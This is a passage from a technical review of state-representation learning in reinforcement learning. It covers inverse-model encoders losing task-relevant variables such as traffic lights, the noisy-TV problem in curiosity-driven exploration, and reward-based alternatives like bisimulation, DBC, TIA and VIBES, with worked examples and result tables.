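In another version, ten coloured circles filled the background, and the program redrew them at random at every step. The inverse-model state again failed to capture the fruit accurately, and its disadvantage grew. Results were similar when the circles bounced around the screen instead. Rakelly and colleagues suggest that an objective that doesn't require the state to include the fruit may fill it with background objects instead. If so, action prediction can in practice both drop the fruit and keep the circles,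 even though in theory it gives no reason to keep the circles. This explanation is untested, because they measured how well the states captured the game's own objects, not the circles.

Rakelly and colleagues also checked whether the learning algorithm had caused the failure. They trained the agent to copy the action values of a second agent, which had access to the true positions of the paddle and the fruit, rather than learn the values by trial and error. The policy based on the inverse-model state still performed poorly. Yet the average error in the copied values was about the same for good and bad encoders. They suspect that small errors in a few states can change behaviour considerably. If so, a low average error is weak evidence that a state representation contains what the agent needs.

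### When the recorded driver obeys the light

Random actions carry no information about the light, unlike a competent driver's actions, so in that respect they are the worst case for preserving it. In *catcher*, a good player moves the paddle towards the fruit, so the fruit's position helps to predict the action. But when Rakelly and colleagues repeated the experiment with data from an optimal policy, the inverse-model state still led to poor performance, probably because the paddle's movement already reveals the action and the fruit's position adds little information.

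The result could be different if the car's movement reveals less about the driver's action. Suppose a driver always goes on green and stops on red, but the movement is too slight to show the choice in a fifth of the recorded steps. Without the light, the inverse model has to guess in those steps, and its average loss over all steps is 0.2 · ln 2 = 0.14. With the light, the loss is 0, so training favours keeping the light.

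AC-State's proof excludes data of this kind because it requires a policy that ignores the exogenous part of the world. In the crossing example, this condition lets AC-State remove every distractor, but it also makes AC-State remove the light. Violating the condition may keep the light, but it can also keep a distractor that happens to correlate with the driver's actions. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge this risk for SMWM.

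In this example, maximizing J_inv as written would instead favour dropping the light. If the state contains the light, the action is certain in advance, so both entropies are 0 and J_inv is 0. If the state lacks the light, J_inv is 0.69 − 0.14 = 0.55. This problem doesn't arise in practice because an inverse model trained in the usual way minimizes only the second entropy.

### Three kinds of uncontrollable variable

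Whether action prediction keeps an uncontrollable variable, and whether losing it does any harm, depends on how the variable enters the decision problem.

| What the variable does | Examples | Does keeping it help to predict actions? | Harm if the state lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the effect of an action | ice on the road, an obstacle | usually | the agent misjudges where its actions lead |
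| Changes which action earns more, without changing the actions' effects | a traffic light, falling fruit | no, if movement reveals the action | the agent chooses the wrong action |
| Adds the same amount to the reward of every action | an unavoidable toll | no, if movement reveals the action | none for the best policy |

Action prediction tends to keep a variable that changes an action's effect, such as ice on the road. Suppose light braking lowers the car's speed by 3 on a dry road and by 1 on ice, while hard braking lowers it by 6 on a dry road and by 3 on ice. A drop of 3 can then mean light braking on a dry road or hard braking on ice. If both surfaces and both actions are equally common, half of all steps have this ambiguous drop. The average prediction loss is 0.35 if the representation leaves out the ice and 0 if it includes it.

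A traffic light would also help with the prediction if a barrier came down whenever it turned red. Pressing the accelerator would then not move the car, and the light's colour would help explain why.

However, a variable can change an action's effect and still be useless to an inverse model. If hard braking on ice lowered the speed by 2 instead of 3, the four possible drops would be 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the model could identify the action from the drop alone. The counterexample to J_inv has the same structure, since s₀ and s₁ differ in where the actions lead. Training a forward model also encourages the representation to keep information about the ice, because the car's next speed is uncertain without it.

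An obstacle stays in the state only if it blocks the agent often enough in the data. The gate in the previous section was shut half the time, and keeping it in the state lowered the loss by 0.13. If the gate were shut in one step out of 500, keeping it would lower the loss by only 0.006, which a bottleneck could easily outweigh.

This makes other vehicles hard to classify. A car beyond a solid divider is simply a distractor, but a car ahead is an obstacle because it would stop the agent's car in a collision. Recorded drives contain few collisions, since drivers usually brake in time, so the car ahead rarely changes the effect of steering or accelerating in that data. Like a traffic light, it matters because of the danger, and action prediction can drop it for the same reason. An encoder trained on simulator data in which a random driver crashes constantly would be more likely to keep it.

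Weather can matter in all three ways. Rain makes the brakes less effective, and it may raise a toll that the driver can't avoid. Rakelly and colleagues also imagine a reward for switching on the headlights in rain and a penalty for switching them on in sunshine. The switch works the same way in any weather, so rain changes only which action is better. If the encoder keeps information about rain because it affects the brakes, the agent can use that information for the headlights too. An agent that controlled only the headlights might never learn to represent rain.

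The toll is the only variable in the table that an encoder can drop without making the best policy worse, by the theorem of Dietterich and colleagues from the first section. The toll still affects the reward, though, so it adds noise to the agent's learning even after the encoder drops it from the state.

### Objects that move predictably

A falling piece of fruit is uncontrollable but easy to predict. Its predictability makes no difference to an inverse model on its own. In *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) give the example of an agent that walks past a pond while ducks swim by. Methods that learn to tell real transitions from false ones can use the ducks to do so, and may create a separate internal state for every arrangement of ducks. An inverse model can ignore the ducks, however regularly they swim. Efroni and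 colleagues count this as a strength and criticize one-step inverse models only for also losing controllable information.

SMWM adds a forward model, which makes predictability matter: as the dot test showed, its training favours dropping what the forward model cannot predict. For a traffic light, one can calculate how strong this effect is. Suppose the internal state represents green as c and red as −c, and the light switches with probability p at each step. The best possible prediction then has an average squared error of

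4 · p · (1 − p) · c²

The error is c² if p is 0.5 and about 0.08c² if p is 0.02. In both cases the encoder can lower the error by shrinking c, and when c reaches 0 the state no longer includes the light. The error is zero for every c only when the light's next colour is certain. In that case the two losses don't determine whether the encoder keeps the light, and the outcome may depend on chance details of training.

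Whether something is predictable also depends on the encoder's input. SMWM's encoder receives one image at a time, and Ivashkov and colleagues note that it cannot capture velocities. A pedestrian walking at a steady pace may therefore look unpredictable, because one image may not show which way they are going. A light on a fixed timer also looks unpredictable unless the timer is visible. Fruit that always falls at the same speed is predictable even from a single image.

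No experiment on SMWM or *CF-JEPA* settles what happens to predictable objects. The uncontrollable dot moved at random. The rectangles in *CF-JEPA* are more predictable, since each one moves along the edge of the image at a constant speed. SMWM planned well on three of the four tasks with two such rectangles in view, but a planner can succeed whether or not its state includes harmless rectangles. The paper reconstructs images from the internal states on Reacher, but the test images contain no rectangles.

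The model in *CF-JEPA* could keep a predictable traffic light in its uncontrollable part. That part has a separate forward model, and the SIGReg loss pushes it to contain some information. The light would still have no effect on the agent's behaviour, because the planner uses only the controllable part.

### Do the exogenous-state models allow a traffic light?

The proofs in this field use formal models of the world that make different assumptions about reward. AC-State uses the Exogenous Block MDP, which Efroni and colleagues introduced. In this model, the endogenous part s and the exogenous part ξ change independently of each other.

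In the crossing example, s is the car's position and ξ is the light's colour. The transitions fit the model because the light switches by itself and the car moves the same way whether the light is red or green.

The crossing's reward fits less clearly. Formally, the reward is R(x, a), where x is the whole observation, including the light. The crossing's rewards satisfy this definition once they are rescaled to the required range of 0 to 1. But Efroni and colleagues also describe the exogenous state in words as one that "does not affect the agent's task", and that description excludes the light.

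Which reading matters depends on what the agent does after exploring. Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), tries fixed sequences of actions and trains a classifier to predict which sequence led to an image. If the classifier can't distinguish two sequences, they lead to the same endogenous state s, and PPE discards one of them. The remaining sequences reach every value of s. Efroni and colleagues prove that these sequences are also good enough for reaching every combination of s and ξ, because the agent cannot influence ξ.

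Another algorithm can then use the sequences to explore and learn a policy for any reward function. That policy can respond to the light if it acts on the full image, but PPE's guarantee on the number of samples covers only the exploration, not learning this response. A policy that acts on s alone cannot respond to the light, so Lamb and colleagues call s sufficient for optimal behaviour only when the reward does not depend on the exogenous part.

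Dietterich and colleagues allow a traffic light explicitly. In their model, where x now stands for the exogenous part of the state, the reward is a sum:

r = r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a)

The variable x appears in both terms. The light belongs in r_end because it affects the difference in reward between going and stopping. No choice of r_exo can remove it. Subtracting some amount at red changes the reward for both actions equally, so going remains worse by 10.

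The subtraction leaves a smaller problem that Dietterich and colleagues call the endogenous MDP, whose value function V_end(e, x) still depends on the light. Although their paper's title refers to removing exogenous state variables, the theorem removes only an exogenous part of the reward. Their procedure for finding exogenous variables also requires that e and x together be enough to reconstruct the original state, so the policy can still use the light.

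The word "exogenous" can mislead readers because these papers use it differently. For Dietterich and colleagues, an exogenous variable may be essential to the decision, while Efroni and colleagues and Lamb and colleagues use the word for things the agent should learn to ignore.

### How the methods' authors respond

Ivashkov and colleagues call SMWM's loss of such information "a feature rather than a bug", drawing on a tradition in psychology that treats perception as preparation for action. They cite James Gibson's idea of affordances, which holds that organisms perceive their surroundings as possibilities for action, such as grasping or avoiding. On this view, a robot that cannot turn an object has little use for the object's orientation.

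The argument works better for describing what an agent can do than for deciding what it should do. A driver can press the accelerator whether the light is red or green, but the light affects whether doing so is a good idea. An agent that represents only what it can do has no basis for that judgement.

The tests of SMWM could not have exposed this weakness. The planner looks for actions that bring the final internal state close to that of a goal image. Even if the internal state contained the light as a separate number, no plan could change the light, so it would add the same amount to every plan's distance and would not affect the planner's choice. The car would drive across on red if its goal were an image of the far side of the crossing. Dropping the light therefore does not hurt performance on goals of this kind, but only because the test does not penalize running a red light.

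Lamb and colleagues reserve "exogenous" for things that "can never interact with the agent", which protects the theorem from most counterexamples that involve obstacles. The traffic light is not exogenous by their wording, since a fine is a kind of interaction, but it can be by their formula, which concerns only transitions. Declaring the light endogenous would not make AC-State keep it, because the loss depends on the recorded images and actions, and in the crossing example an encoder can minimize it without the colour.

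*CF-JEPA* concedes more directly in its conclusion that a person working next to the robot "would require extending the model", because the uncontrollable part of the scene would then affect the controllable part. This covers a person who blocks the arm or moves the cube, but not the traffic light, which never affects how the car moves and so satisfies the model's assumption that the uncontrollable part has no such effect. A person near the robot can also matter while that assumption still holds, since the robot should slow down well before they touch the arm.

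Rakelly and colleagues grant that an insufficient objective can work well on simulated benchmarks, and they leave it to future work to find the classes of problems in which it is safe. Problems that meet Lamb and colleagues' condition on the reward form one such class. But a designer must know something about the reward to check that condition, and a main attraction of these methods is that they can learn a state before anyone has chosen a task.

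## Noise that the agent can switch on: the noisy-TV problem

An encoder trained to predict actions can discard information about a traffic light, but it can also keep information that is useless. It does the latter when the agent's own actions cause random changes in what it observes. The standard example is a television that shows random pictures when the agent switches it on. Researchers first noticed the problem as a fault in a reward while studying how agents explore.

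### Rewarding an agent for prediction errors

If a task gives no reward until the very end, such as at the exit of a maze, the agent can learn from a curiosity bonus in the meantime. Pathak and colleagues designed their inverse-model features for this bonus, which rewards bad predictions. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define it as

r_t = −log p(φ(x_{t+1}) | x_t, a_t)

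Here x_t is the observation at time t, φ is the encoder, and p is the probability the forward model assigned to what happened next. In their experiments the reward is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features.

A new room earns a high reward at first, but the reward shrinks as the forward model learns what the room looks like, and the agent moves on. Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. With features from an inverse model, the agent scored higher than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, it collected points because the remaining bricks formed more and more complicated patterns. It also learned to stay alive, since dying sent it back to the start of the game, which the forward model already predicted well.

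All of this relies on prediction errors falling with experience, but errors on random noise don't fall. Suppose one pixel of a television is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability at every step. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25, however long the agent watches. Burda and colleagues make the general point that even with a perfect forward model, the expected reward equals the entropy of the transition, so the agent seeks out the most random transitions it can find.

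A small constant reward can be worth more in the long run than a large reward that shrinks. Suppose an agent earns 4 the first time it visits a new room, and the reward halves with each later visit. These rewards add up to at most 8. If the agent earns 0.5 per step for watching the television and the discount factor is 0.99, watching it forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50.

### From 1991 to a television in a maze

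Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991, according to the history in Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*. To address the problem of noise, he suggested in the same year rewarding the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself.

The inverse-model features of Pathak and colleagues revived interest in the simpler reward in 2017 because they seemed to remove the noise beforehand. Like the moving leaves, a television that changes its picture whatever the agent does doesn't need to be included in the features, so it need not add to the prediction error.

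Burda and colleagues tested this with a simulated television. Their maze had nine rooms, and the agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room farthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 for arriving there. An agent trained on that reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. With curiosity added, the agent usually learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which switched the television to a random channel.

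Burda and colleagues compared inverse-model features with random features, the outputs of an untrained network with fixed random weights. Without the television, curiosity worked with both. With it, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long runs. They don't say which features worked better with the television. The failure of random features is unsurprising because nothing in them filters out the picture, but inverse-model features were supposed to filter it out.

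### Why a remote control defeats the inverse model

Suppose the agent chooses at random among moving forward, turning left, turning right, doing nothing and pressing the remote. Doing nothing and pressing the remote both leave the agent where it is, so an inverse model can't use the agent's position to distinguish them. It can usually use the television instead, because the picture changes only after a press.

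The encoder processes one image at a time, so it cannot record a change. The inverse model detects the change by comparing the encoder's outputs for the picture before and after the action. If the encoder sorts the possible pictures into m equally likely groups, one press in m brings up a picture from the same group as the previous one, and the inverse model cannot detect the change.

The next table shows the inverse model's average loss over the steps in which the agent stays still, half of which are presses. The last column shows the curiosity reward for a press, −log(1/m), once the forward model has learned everything it can.

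| Groups of pictures that the encoder distinguishes | Loss of the inverse model | Reward for each press |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the picture is dropped) | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 4.61 |

Training the inverse model therefore favours recording the picture in finer and finer detail. Each refinement raises the reward for pressing the remote, because the forward model receives the action as an input and can predict that a new picture will appear, but not which one.

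The inverse model is working correctly here. The agent can control the television, so AC-State's model of the world could not treat it as exogenous. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) built several distractors of this kind in *CIG*, and they describe the agent as having full control over when the picture changes and none over what appears. The picture still does not help the agent find the exit.

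The effect depends on the TV picture being the best evidence that the agent pressed the button. If the image also showed a robot finger pushing the button, the inverse model could identify the action from the finger, and the TV picture would add nothing. The same condition determined whether action prediction keeps a traffic light.

### Rewards that leave out the noise

Later methods mostly keep the idea of curiosity and change the formula, so that noise stops paying.

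Mavor-Parker and colleagues subtract an estimate of the noise. Their network has two outputs, a prediction ŝ of the next observation s and an estimate σ̂² of the prediction's variance. For an observation with D values, the reward is

r = (1/D) · Σ [(s_j − ŝ_j)² − η · σ̂_j²]

where η sets how much to subtract. For the black-or-white pixel, the squared error and the estimated variance both settle at 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is 0. For the games Mario and Space Invaders they set η to 2. Noise that the network has estimated correctly then earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so watching the television costs the agent reward.

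The network learns its variance estimate by minimizing the training loss. A higher σ̂² reduces the loss from a large error but adds a penalty proportional to log σ̂². With equal weights, the total is lowest when σ̂² equals the average squared error, which includes errors the network could still learn to avoid. If the forward model's squared error in a new room is 0.1, the variance estimate can also settle at 0.1, and the reward then disappears before the model has learned the room. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee to subtract only the noise, and that the estimates are less reliable in unfamiliar places.

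Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, return to Schmidhuber's remedy and reward learning progress. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses the reward

r_t = g(o_t, a_t) − ε_t

The term ε_t is the logarithm of the forward model's current mean squared error. The term g is a second network's estimate of what that logarithm was before the forward model's latest update. For the television, the error is about 0.25 before and after the update, so the reward averages 0. If the error for an opening door falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is ln 0.2 − ln 0.1 = 0.69, and it falls to 0 when there is nothing more to learn about the door.

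Hou and colleagues call this reward a monotone indicator of information gain, which is how much new data change what the model has learned about its parameters. Their theorem proves only that, under its assumptions, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and each is zero when the other is, so a larger reward need not mean a larger gain.

Joseph and colleagues estimate information gain more directly, from the disagreement among five forward models that start from different random weights and train on the same data. Where data are scarce, the models make different predictions. For the television pixel, they all end up predicting 0.5. Each is as wrong as before, but they agree. An earlier method, Plan2Explore, already used this disagreement as a reward. Conditional Information Gain (CIG) also takes into account what the agent would have learned earlier in the same plan,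 which is a sequence of 15 steps simulated in a world model:

r_t = log(K_tt + σ²d − k_tᵀ K̃⁻¹ k_t)

- K_tt is the disagreement at step t.
- σ²d is the estimated noise, added up over the d numbers of the internal state.
- The last term is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps already account for. The vector k_t measures the overlap with those steps, and the matrix K̃ holds the earlier steps' own disagreements and overlaps, plus the noise.

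Suppose the noise term is 1 and the disagreement at a doorway is 9. The first visit earns ln(9 + 1) = 2.30. A second step with the same disagreement earns ln(10 − 81/10) = 0.64, while one with an unrelated disagreement of the same size earns 2.30 again. Pressing the remote earns ln 1 = 0 once the models agree.

### Tests in which the agent holds the remote

Mavor-Parker and colleagues first tested agents in small grid worlds with four or six rooms, where an otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. This noise made an agent rewarded for plain prediction error visit far fewer states, but it had almost no effect on the agent with noise subtraction. In Mario and Space Invaders, the extra action replaced the game image with random photographs, and noise subtraction did better than both inverse-model features and random network distillation (RND).

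RND was also meant to solve the noisy-TV problem. It rewards the error that one network makes in reproducing the output of a second, fixed random network for the same image. Because this involves no forecast, a picture that the agent has seen often enough brings no reward, however unexpectedly it appears. A television with a few channels therefore stops attracting the agent, but one with an almost endless supply of new pictures does not. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that this is probably why RND failed in their tests.

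How much harm the noise does also depends on how hard the real reward is to find. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and Kim, 2024) added action-triggered noise to several grid worlds. Both RND and the method from Pathak and colleagues failed when the agent had to fetch a key and open a door. In a small empty room, every method tested still learned to reach the goal.

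Hou and colleagues compared more of the methods in a simulation of a car in a valley. They gave the agent an extra control. Whenever the agent set it above zero, the car froze and the agent received random numbers instead of the car's position and speed. The table shows the share of 100 regions of the state space that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Basis of the reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
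|---|---|---|---|
| Error in inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

Inverse-model features went from second best in this table to worst. That fits the argument about the remote control, because a random reading shows that the agent used the extra control.

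The ranking of the replies is less certain. With noise present, LPM leads disagreement by 6 percentage points, but LPM's result has a standard deviation of 14.6. Without noise, LPM covered less than disagreement did. Noise subtraction did much worse here than in its original tests, so its robustness may depend on the environment or on tuning.

One test used a three-room maze with 2,176 positions, where the agent's view was replaced with a random photograph when it stood idle. LPM visited 1,340 positions, more than any other method. Without the noise, LPM visited 1,269 positions, slightly fewer than the 1,276 visited by a method that rewards distance from states seen earlier in the same episode. Since LPM visited more positions with noise than without it, small differences in this maze probably mean little.

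Joseph and colleagues used larger grid worlds, in which the agent had to open a series of doors or find keys. The action for dropping an object randomly changed the colours of the floor or, in one task, of an orb. They counted how often agents completed the tasks without being rewarded for doing so. With this distractor present, RND, inverse-model curiosity and three other methods fell to almost no successes on all three tasks. CIG and Plan2Explore still succeeded, CIG more often.

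In both of these methods, disagreement filters out the noise. CIG's additional terms make exploration more efficient, but they didn't help everywhere. In one grid world without the distractor, a method that rewards visiting varied states had about twice as many successes as CIG. On a button puzzle with the distractor, a combination of two older rewards performed best, and Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation for that result.

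They also describe disagreement as immune to the distractor "by construction". It is immune only once the models agree, and the agent has to watch the TV a lot before they do. This may be why disagreement still lost a third of its coverage in the valley.

### Learnable is not the same as relevant

Each reply separates changes that a forward model can learn to predict from those it can't. The rewards don't depend on whether a change matters to the task.

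| | Matters to the task | Does not matter to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable | A door that opens with a key: rewarded until learned | A car radio with fixed stations: rewarded until learned |
| Not learnable | A pedestrian who steps out at random: no lasting reward | A television with random pictures: no lasting reward |

An agent can spend a long time on a useless object if there is a lot to learn about it. Suppose the television plays a fixed film of 10,000 frames, and the forward model must train on each frame ten times to learn it. The agent then keeps earning reward from the film for 100,000 steps. The button puzzle in Joseph and colleagues' tests has 512 configurations, because it has nine buttons that can each be on or off. Pressing a button switches it and its neighbours. The score was the share of configurations the agent visited, so playing with the buttons was the task. If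 the same panel stood next to an exit the agent was supposed to find, CIG would reward the agent just as much for playing with it.

The other error is to lose interest in random events that matter. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a natural example in the Atari game Bank Heist, although Burda and colleagues had noticed no such trap in their experiments with games. The player drives a getaway car through a maze, robs banks and avoids the police. Whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. An agent with inverse-model features drove in and out endlessly, dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the banks' positions nor the explosions.

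This behaviour also raised the agent's score, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. With noise subtraction added, the agent explored more of the maze but scored lower. Mavor-Parker and colleagues conclude that a game's score can be a poor measure of exploration. The result also shows that an unpredictable event can still be worth points.

In the pedestrian example, the loss is only partial. The agent can't learn when someone will step out, but it can learn what happens if it brakes, and it earns reward for that until its forward model predicts the result well. After that, curiosity gives it no reason to practise at the crossing, and with η = 2 it has a reason to stay away. A task reward that penalizes collisions can make up for this, because the agent normally adds the curiosity reward to the task reward. An agent that explores before anyone has set a task, as in Joseph and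 colleagues' tests, has no task reward to make up for it.

What counts as not learnable also depends on the forward model. Burda and colleagues point out that a weak model or missing information has the same effect as true randomness. For example, an agent that sees one image at a time can't learn when a traffic light on a hidden timer will change. A reward for learning progress would therefore give it no lasting reason to watch the light, even if a model with a longer memory could predict the change.

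These replies also leave the internal state largely unchanged, because they change the agent's reward, not what its encoder keeps. CIG uses a world model that reconstructs whole images, so its training still favours storing the random colours of the floor. With an inverse model, an agent that stops pressing the remote collects fewer examples in which the picture identifies the action, which weakens but does not remove the incentive to keep the picture. The task determines whether the picture belongs in the state, and prediction errors contain no information about the task, whether they stay high, fall or differ between models.

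## The case for keeping what predicts reward

Unlike prediction errors, rewards depend on the task. A driver loses reward for running a red light or hitting another car, although the driver controls neither the light nor the other car. An internal state that keeps only what predicts reward can therefore include the light and the other car but leave out clouds and billboards.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* that a variable can matter without affecting the current reward if it influences something that influences a later reward. Their ideal state therefore predicts both the reward and its own future values.

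### When two states count as the same

Bisimulation turns this idea into a definition. An encoder may merge two states s₁ and s₂ only if, for every action a:

- R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a);
- P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a) for every group G of merged states.

Here P(G | s, a) is the probability that the next state belongs to G. An encoder that merges nothing also satisfies both conditions, so the useful bisimulation is the one with the fewest groups. In a small problem, one can find it by grouping states that have the same rewards, then repeatedly splitting any group whose members lead to different groups until no such group remains.

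At the crossing, going earns +1 on green and −10 on red, so the first condition separates the two colours. If the reward arrives only after the car has crossed, waiting earns the same at red and green. But going leads to different groups depending on the colour, so the second condition separates them.

Suppose an agent moves a paddle to catch fruit falling down a screen with five columns. The paddle can move one column per step, and the agent earns +1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. With the paddle in column 3 and one step left, moving left catches a fruit in column 2 but misses one in column 4. The rewards differ, so these two states cannot be merged. One step earlier, every action earns 0 in both cases, but the same move leads to states that must be kept separate, so the earlier states must be kept separate too. The same reasoning applies to each step before that, so the state includes the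 fruit's column long before the agent catches or misses it.

Some fruit positions still merge. If the paddle is in column 1 with one step left, it will miss a fruit in column 4 or column 5 however it moves, so the two positions are equivalent. States that differ only in the coloured circles in the background also merge, because the circles affect neither the rewards nor what happens next in the game.

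An agent whose state predicted only the immediate reward would learn the fruit's column only one step before the fruit landed. Waiting in column 3, it could catch fruit in three of the five columns, while an agent that sees the fruit two steps ahead can reach all five. In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) give a similar example. A walking humanoid's centre of mass is enough to predict a reward for moving forward, but the agent may need the pose of the whole body to choose its next movement.

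Walsh and colleagues review five kinds of abstraction, from those that preserve the one-step model to those that preserve only the optimal policy. Bisimulation is at the strict end of that range. Merged states have the same rewards and equivalent futures, so they also have the same action values. A bisimulation is therefore Q∗-sufficient, and Q-learning on it converges to an optimal policy.

### Learning distances instead of groups

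Exact groups rarely work with continuous states, because the smallest difference in reward splits a group. Researchers therefore use a distance, the bisimulation metric:

d(s₁, s₂) = max over a of [(1 − c) · |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c · W(s₁, s₂, a)]

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states. It measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other, with d itself as the distance between states. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future. States at distance 0 are bisimilar.

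In 2020 Zhang and colleagues turned this metric into a training method for images, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). It repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the program records images, actions and rewards.
2. The program pairs each recorded step with another one chosen at random.
3. For each pair it adds the difference in reward to γ times the distance between the predicted next internal states.
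4. It adjusts the encoder until the distance between the two current internal states matches this sum.

The program also trains the forward model and the policy as it runs. DBC drops the maximum over actions, which takes too much computation for images, and compares only what happens under the agent's current policy.

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC in a driving simulator with 20 other moving vehicles. The reward increased with progress along a highway and decreased with collisions and steering. The other vehicles therefore mattered to the reward, unlike the distractors in the tests of SMWM and *CF-JEPA*. The next table compares DBC with an agent that learned directly from pixels and with DeepMDP, an earlier method that also learns a compact model of the environment.

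| Method | Successful episodes | Average distance | Crash intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from pixels | 12% | 123 m | 4,604 |
| DeepMDP | 17% | 107 m | 1,958 |
| DBC | 24% | 179 m | 2,673 |

DBC drove farthest, but its crashes were more severe than DeepMDP's, and all three agents failed in most episodes. A map of DBC's internal states gives more direct evidence, because images with an obstacle on the right lay close together whether the obstacle was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck.

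### Two branches that draw one picture

Unlike DBC, which never reconstructs an image, Fu and colleagues kept reconstruction but divided the work between two branches. They started from Dreamer, a world model that reconstructs images, and trained it at three sizes to control a running robot. With a plain background, size hardly mattered. With a complex background, every version did worse, but larger versions did better than smaller ones. The task was the same, so they conclude that the background was using up the model's capacity.

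Their method, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), has a task branch s⁺ and a distractor branch s⁻, each with its own forward model. Four training signals shape them:

- The task branch has to predict the reward.
- A small network tries to predict the reward from s⁻, and an adversarial loss trains the distractor branch to make it fail.
- Each branch draws an image, and a learned mask M, with values between 0 and 1, combines them: image = M · image⁺ + (1 − M) · image⁻.
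- An extra decoder tries to draw the whole image from s⁻ alone.

Without the extra decoder, the distractor branch could encode nothing. It would then satisfy the adversarial loss, because it would contain no information about reward, and the task branch would have to reconstruct the whole image. The policy uses only s⁺.

When an agent had to move a block to a goal among similar-looking blocks, Dreamer often mistook a distractor for the target. TIA kept the target and the goal, and its lead over Dreamer grew with the number of distractors. TIA also beat DBC and a version of Dreamer with an inverse model on three robot tasks with video backgrounds. The small network's predictions from s⁻ were no better than guessing the average reward.

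That last check is limited because the adversarial loss covers only what s⁻ reveals about the reward by itself. Suppose that when the fruit lands, the fruit and the paddle are each independently on the left or the right with equal probability. The chance of a catch is then one half whichever side the fruit is on, so the distractor branch can contain the fruit without helping to predict the reward. The fruit stays in the task branch because it is needed to predict the reward at landing, but a distractor that merely correlates with reward can enter the same way.

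TIA also assumes that the two branches evolve independently. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when a distractor collides with the target, though they expect such a distractor to end up in the task branch.

### Comparing the state with the full history

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* presents a method called VIBES, which replaces Dreamer's reconstruction loss and aims at bisimulation groups instead of distances. At each step t, training maximizes

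log p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − log q(z_t | full history) + log p(r_t | z_t, a_t)

The last term trains the internal state to predict the reward. The first two terms compare two forecasts of the next internal state. The forward model p receives only the previous internal state and action, while the adversary q, a second network, receives all earlier images, actions and internal states. If the adversary forecasts better, the previous internal state lacked information that helps predict the next one.

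In the fruit game, the reward term makes the state include the fruit's column at landing. Suppose the column is left or right with equal probability and the state one step earlier lacks it. The forward model can assign the correct next state a probability of only 1/2, while the adversary assigns it 1. The difference in log probability is ln(1/2) = −0.69, and it rises to 0 if the earlier state includes the column. The same comparison applies at each earlier step, so the state includes the column throughout the fruit's fall.

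The paper proves that the best solutions are bisimulations if the state can satisfy both requirements exactly. VIBES adds noise to its internal state, which rules out an exact solution, so the theorem describes an ideal case. The theorem also doesn't imply that distractors disappear, because a state that contained the whole history would meet both requirements. The noise and a fixed limit on the size of the state's values push VIBES to drop distractors, because together they restrict how much information the state can hold.

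The main test used six simulated control tasks in which videos played in the background, body colours changed and the camera moved. The table gives average returns after 500,000 steps, with background videos the agents hadn't seen in training. HRSSM is another method based on bisimulation, and CoRe uses contrastive learning.

| Method | Average over six tasks | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 |
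| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 598 |
| CoRe | 586 | 340 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction | 417 | 360 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 |
| DBC | 68 | 89 |

Reacher matters most here because its goal appears in a random place and no action can move it. The paper suggests that many methods lose information about the goal because they focus on what the agent's actions affect, while VIBES has to keep it to predict the reward. The result fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. None of the competing methods was an inverse model of the kind SMWM uses, and DBC failed on every task even though it also learns from reward. The adversary made almost no difference on Reacher, so VIBES's performance there probably came mostly from predicting the reward.

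VIBES did not win everywhere. CoRe scored higher on two of the six tasks, including a walking task by 744 to 574.

Two robot tasks, lifting a cube and turning a tap, had photographs of real rooms as backgrounds. VIBES scored 562 and 757, while DreamerV3 scored 607 and 851 with about three times as many learned parameters. The differences were not statistically significant over six training runs. TIA had scored 274 and 47 in earlier tests. The internal states of VIBES and DreamerV3 differed more than their scores. Each image of the cube task was matched to the five most similar internal states from other episodes. With DreamerV3, 41% of these came from the same room as the image, compared with 8% for VIBES and about 1% expected by chance. DreamerV3 still performed well, so storing the background does not always prevent an agent from learning the task.

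### When the task changes

A state trained on one reward can work for another if the new reward depends on the same things. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal bisimulation state contains all the direct and indirect causes of the reward. In their experiments, an encoder trained on walking also worked for standing and running without further training. They would not expect it to work for picking up objects, since representing objects doesn't help predict the reward for walking.

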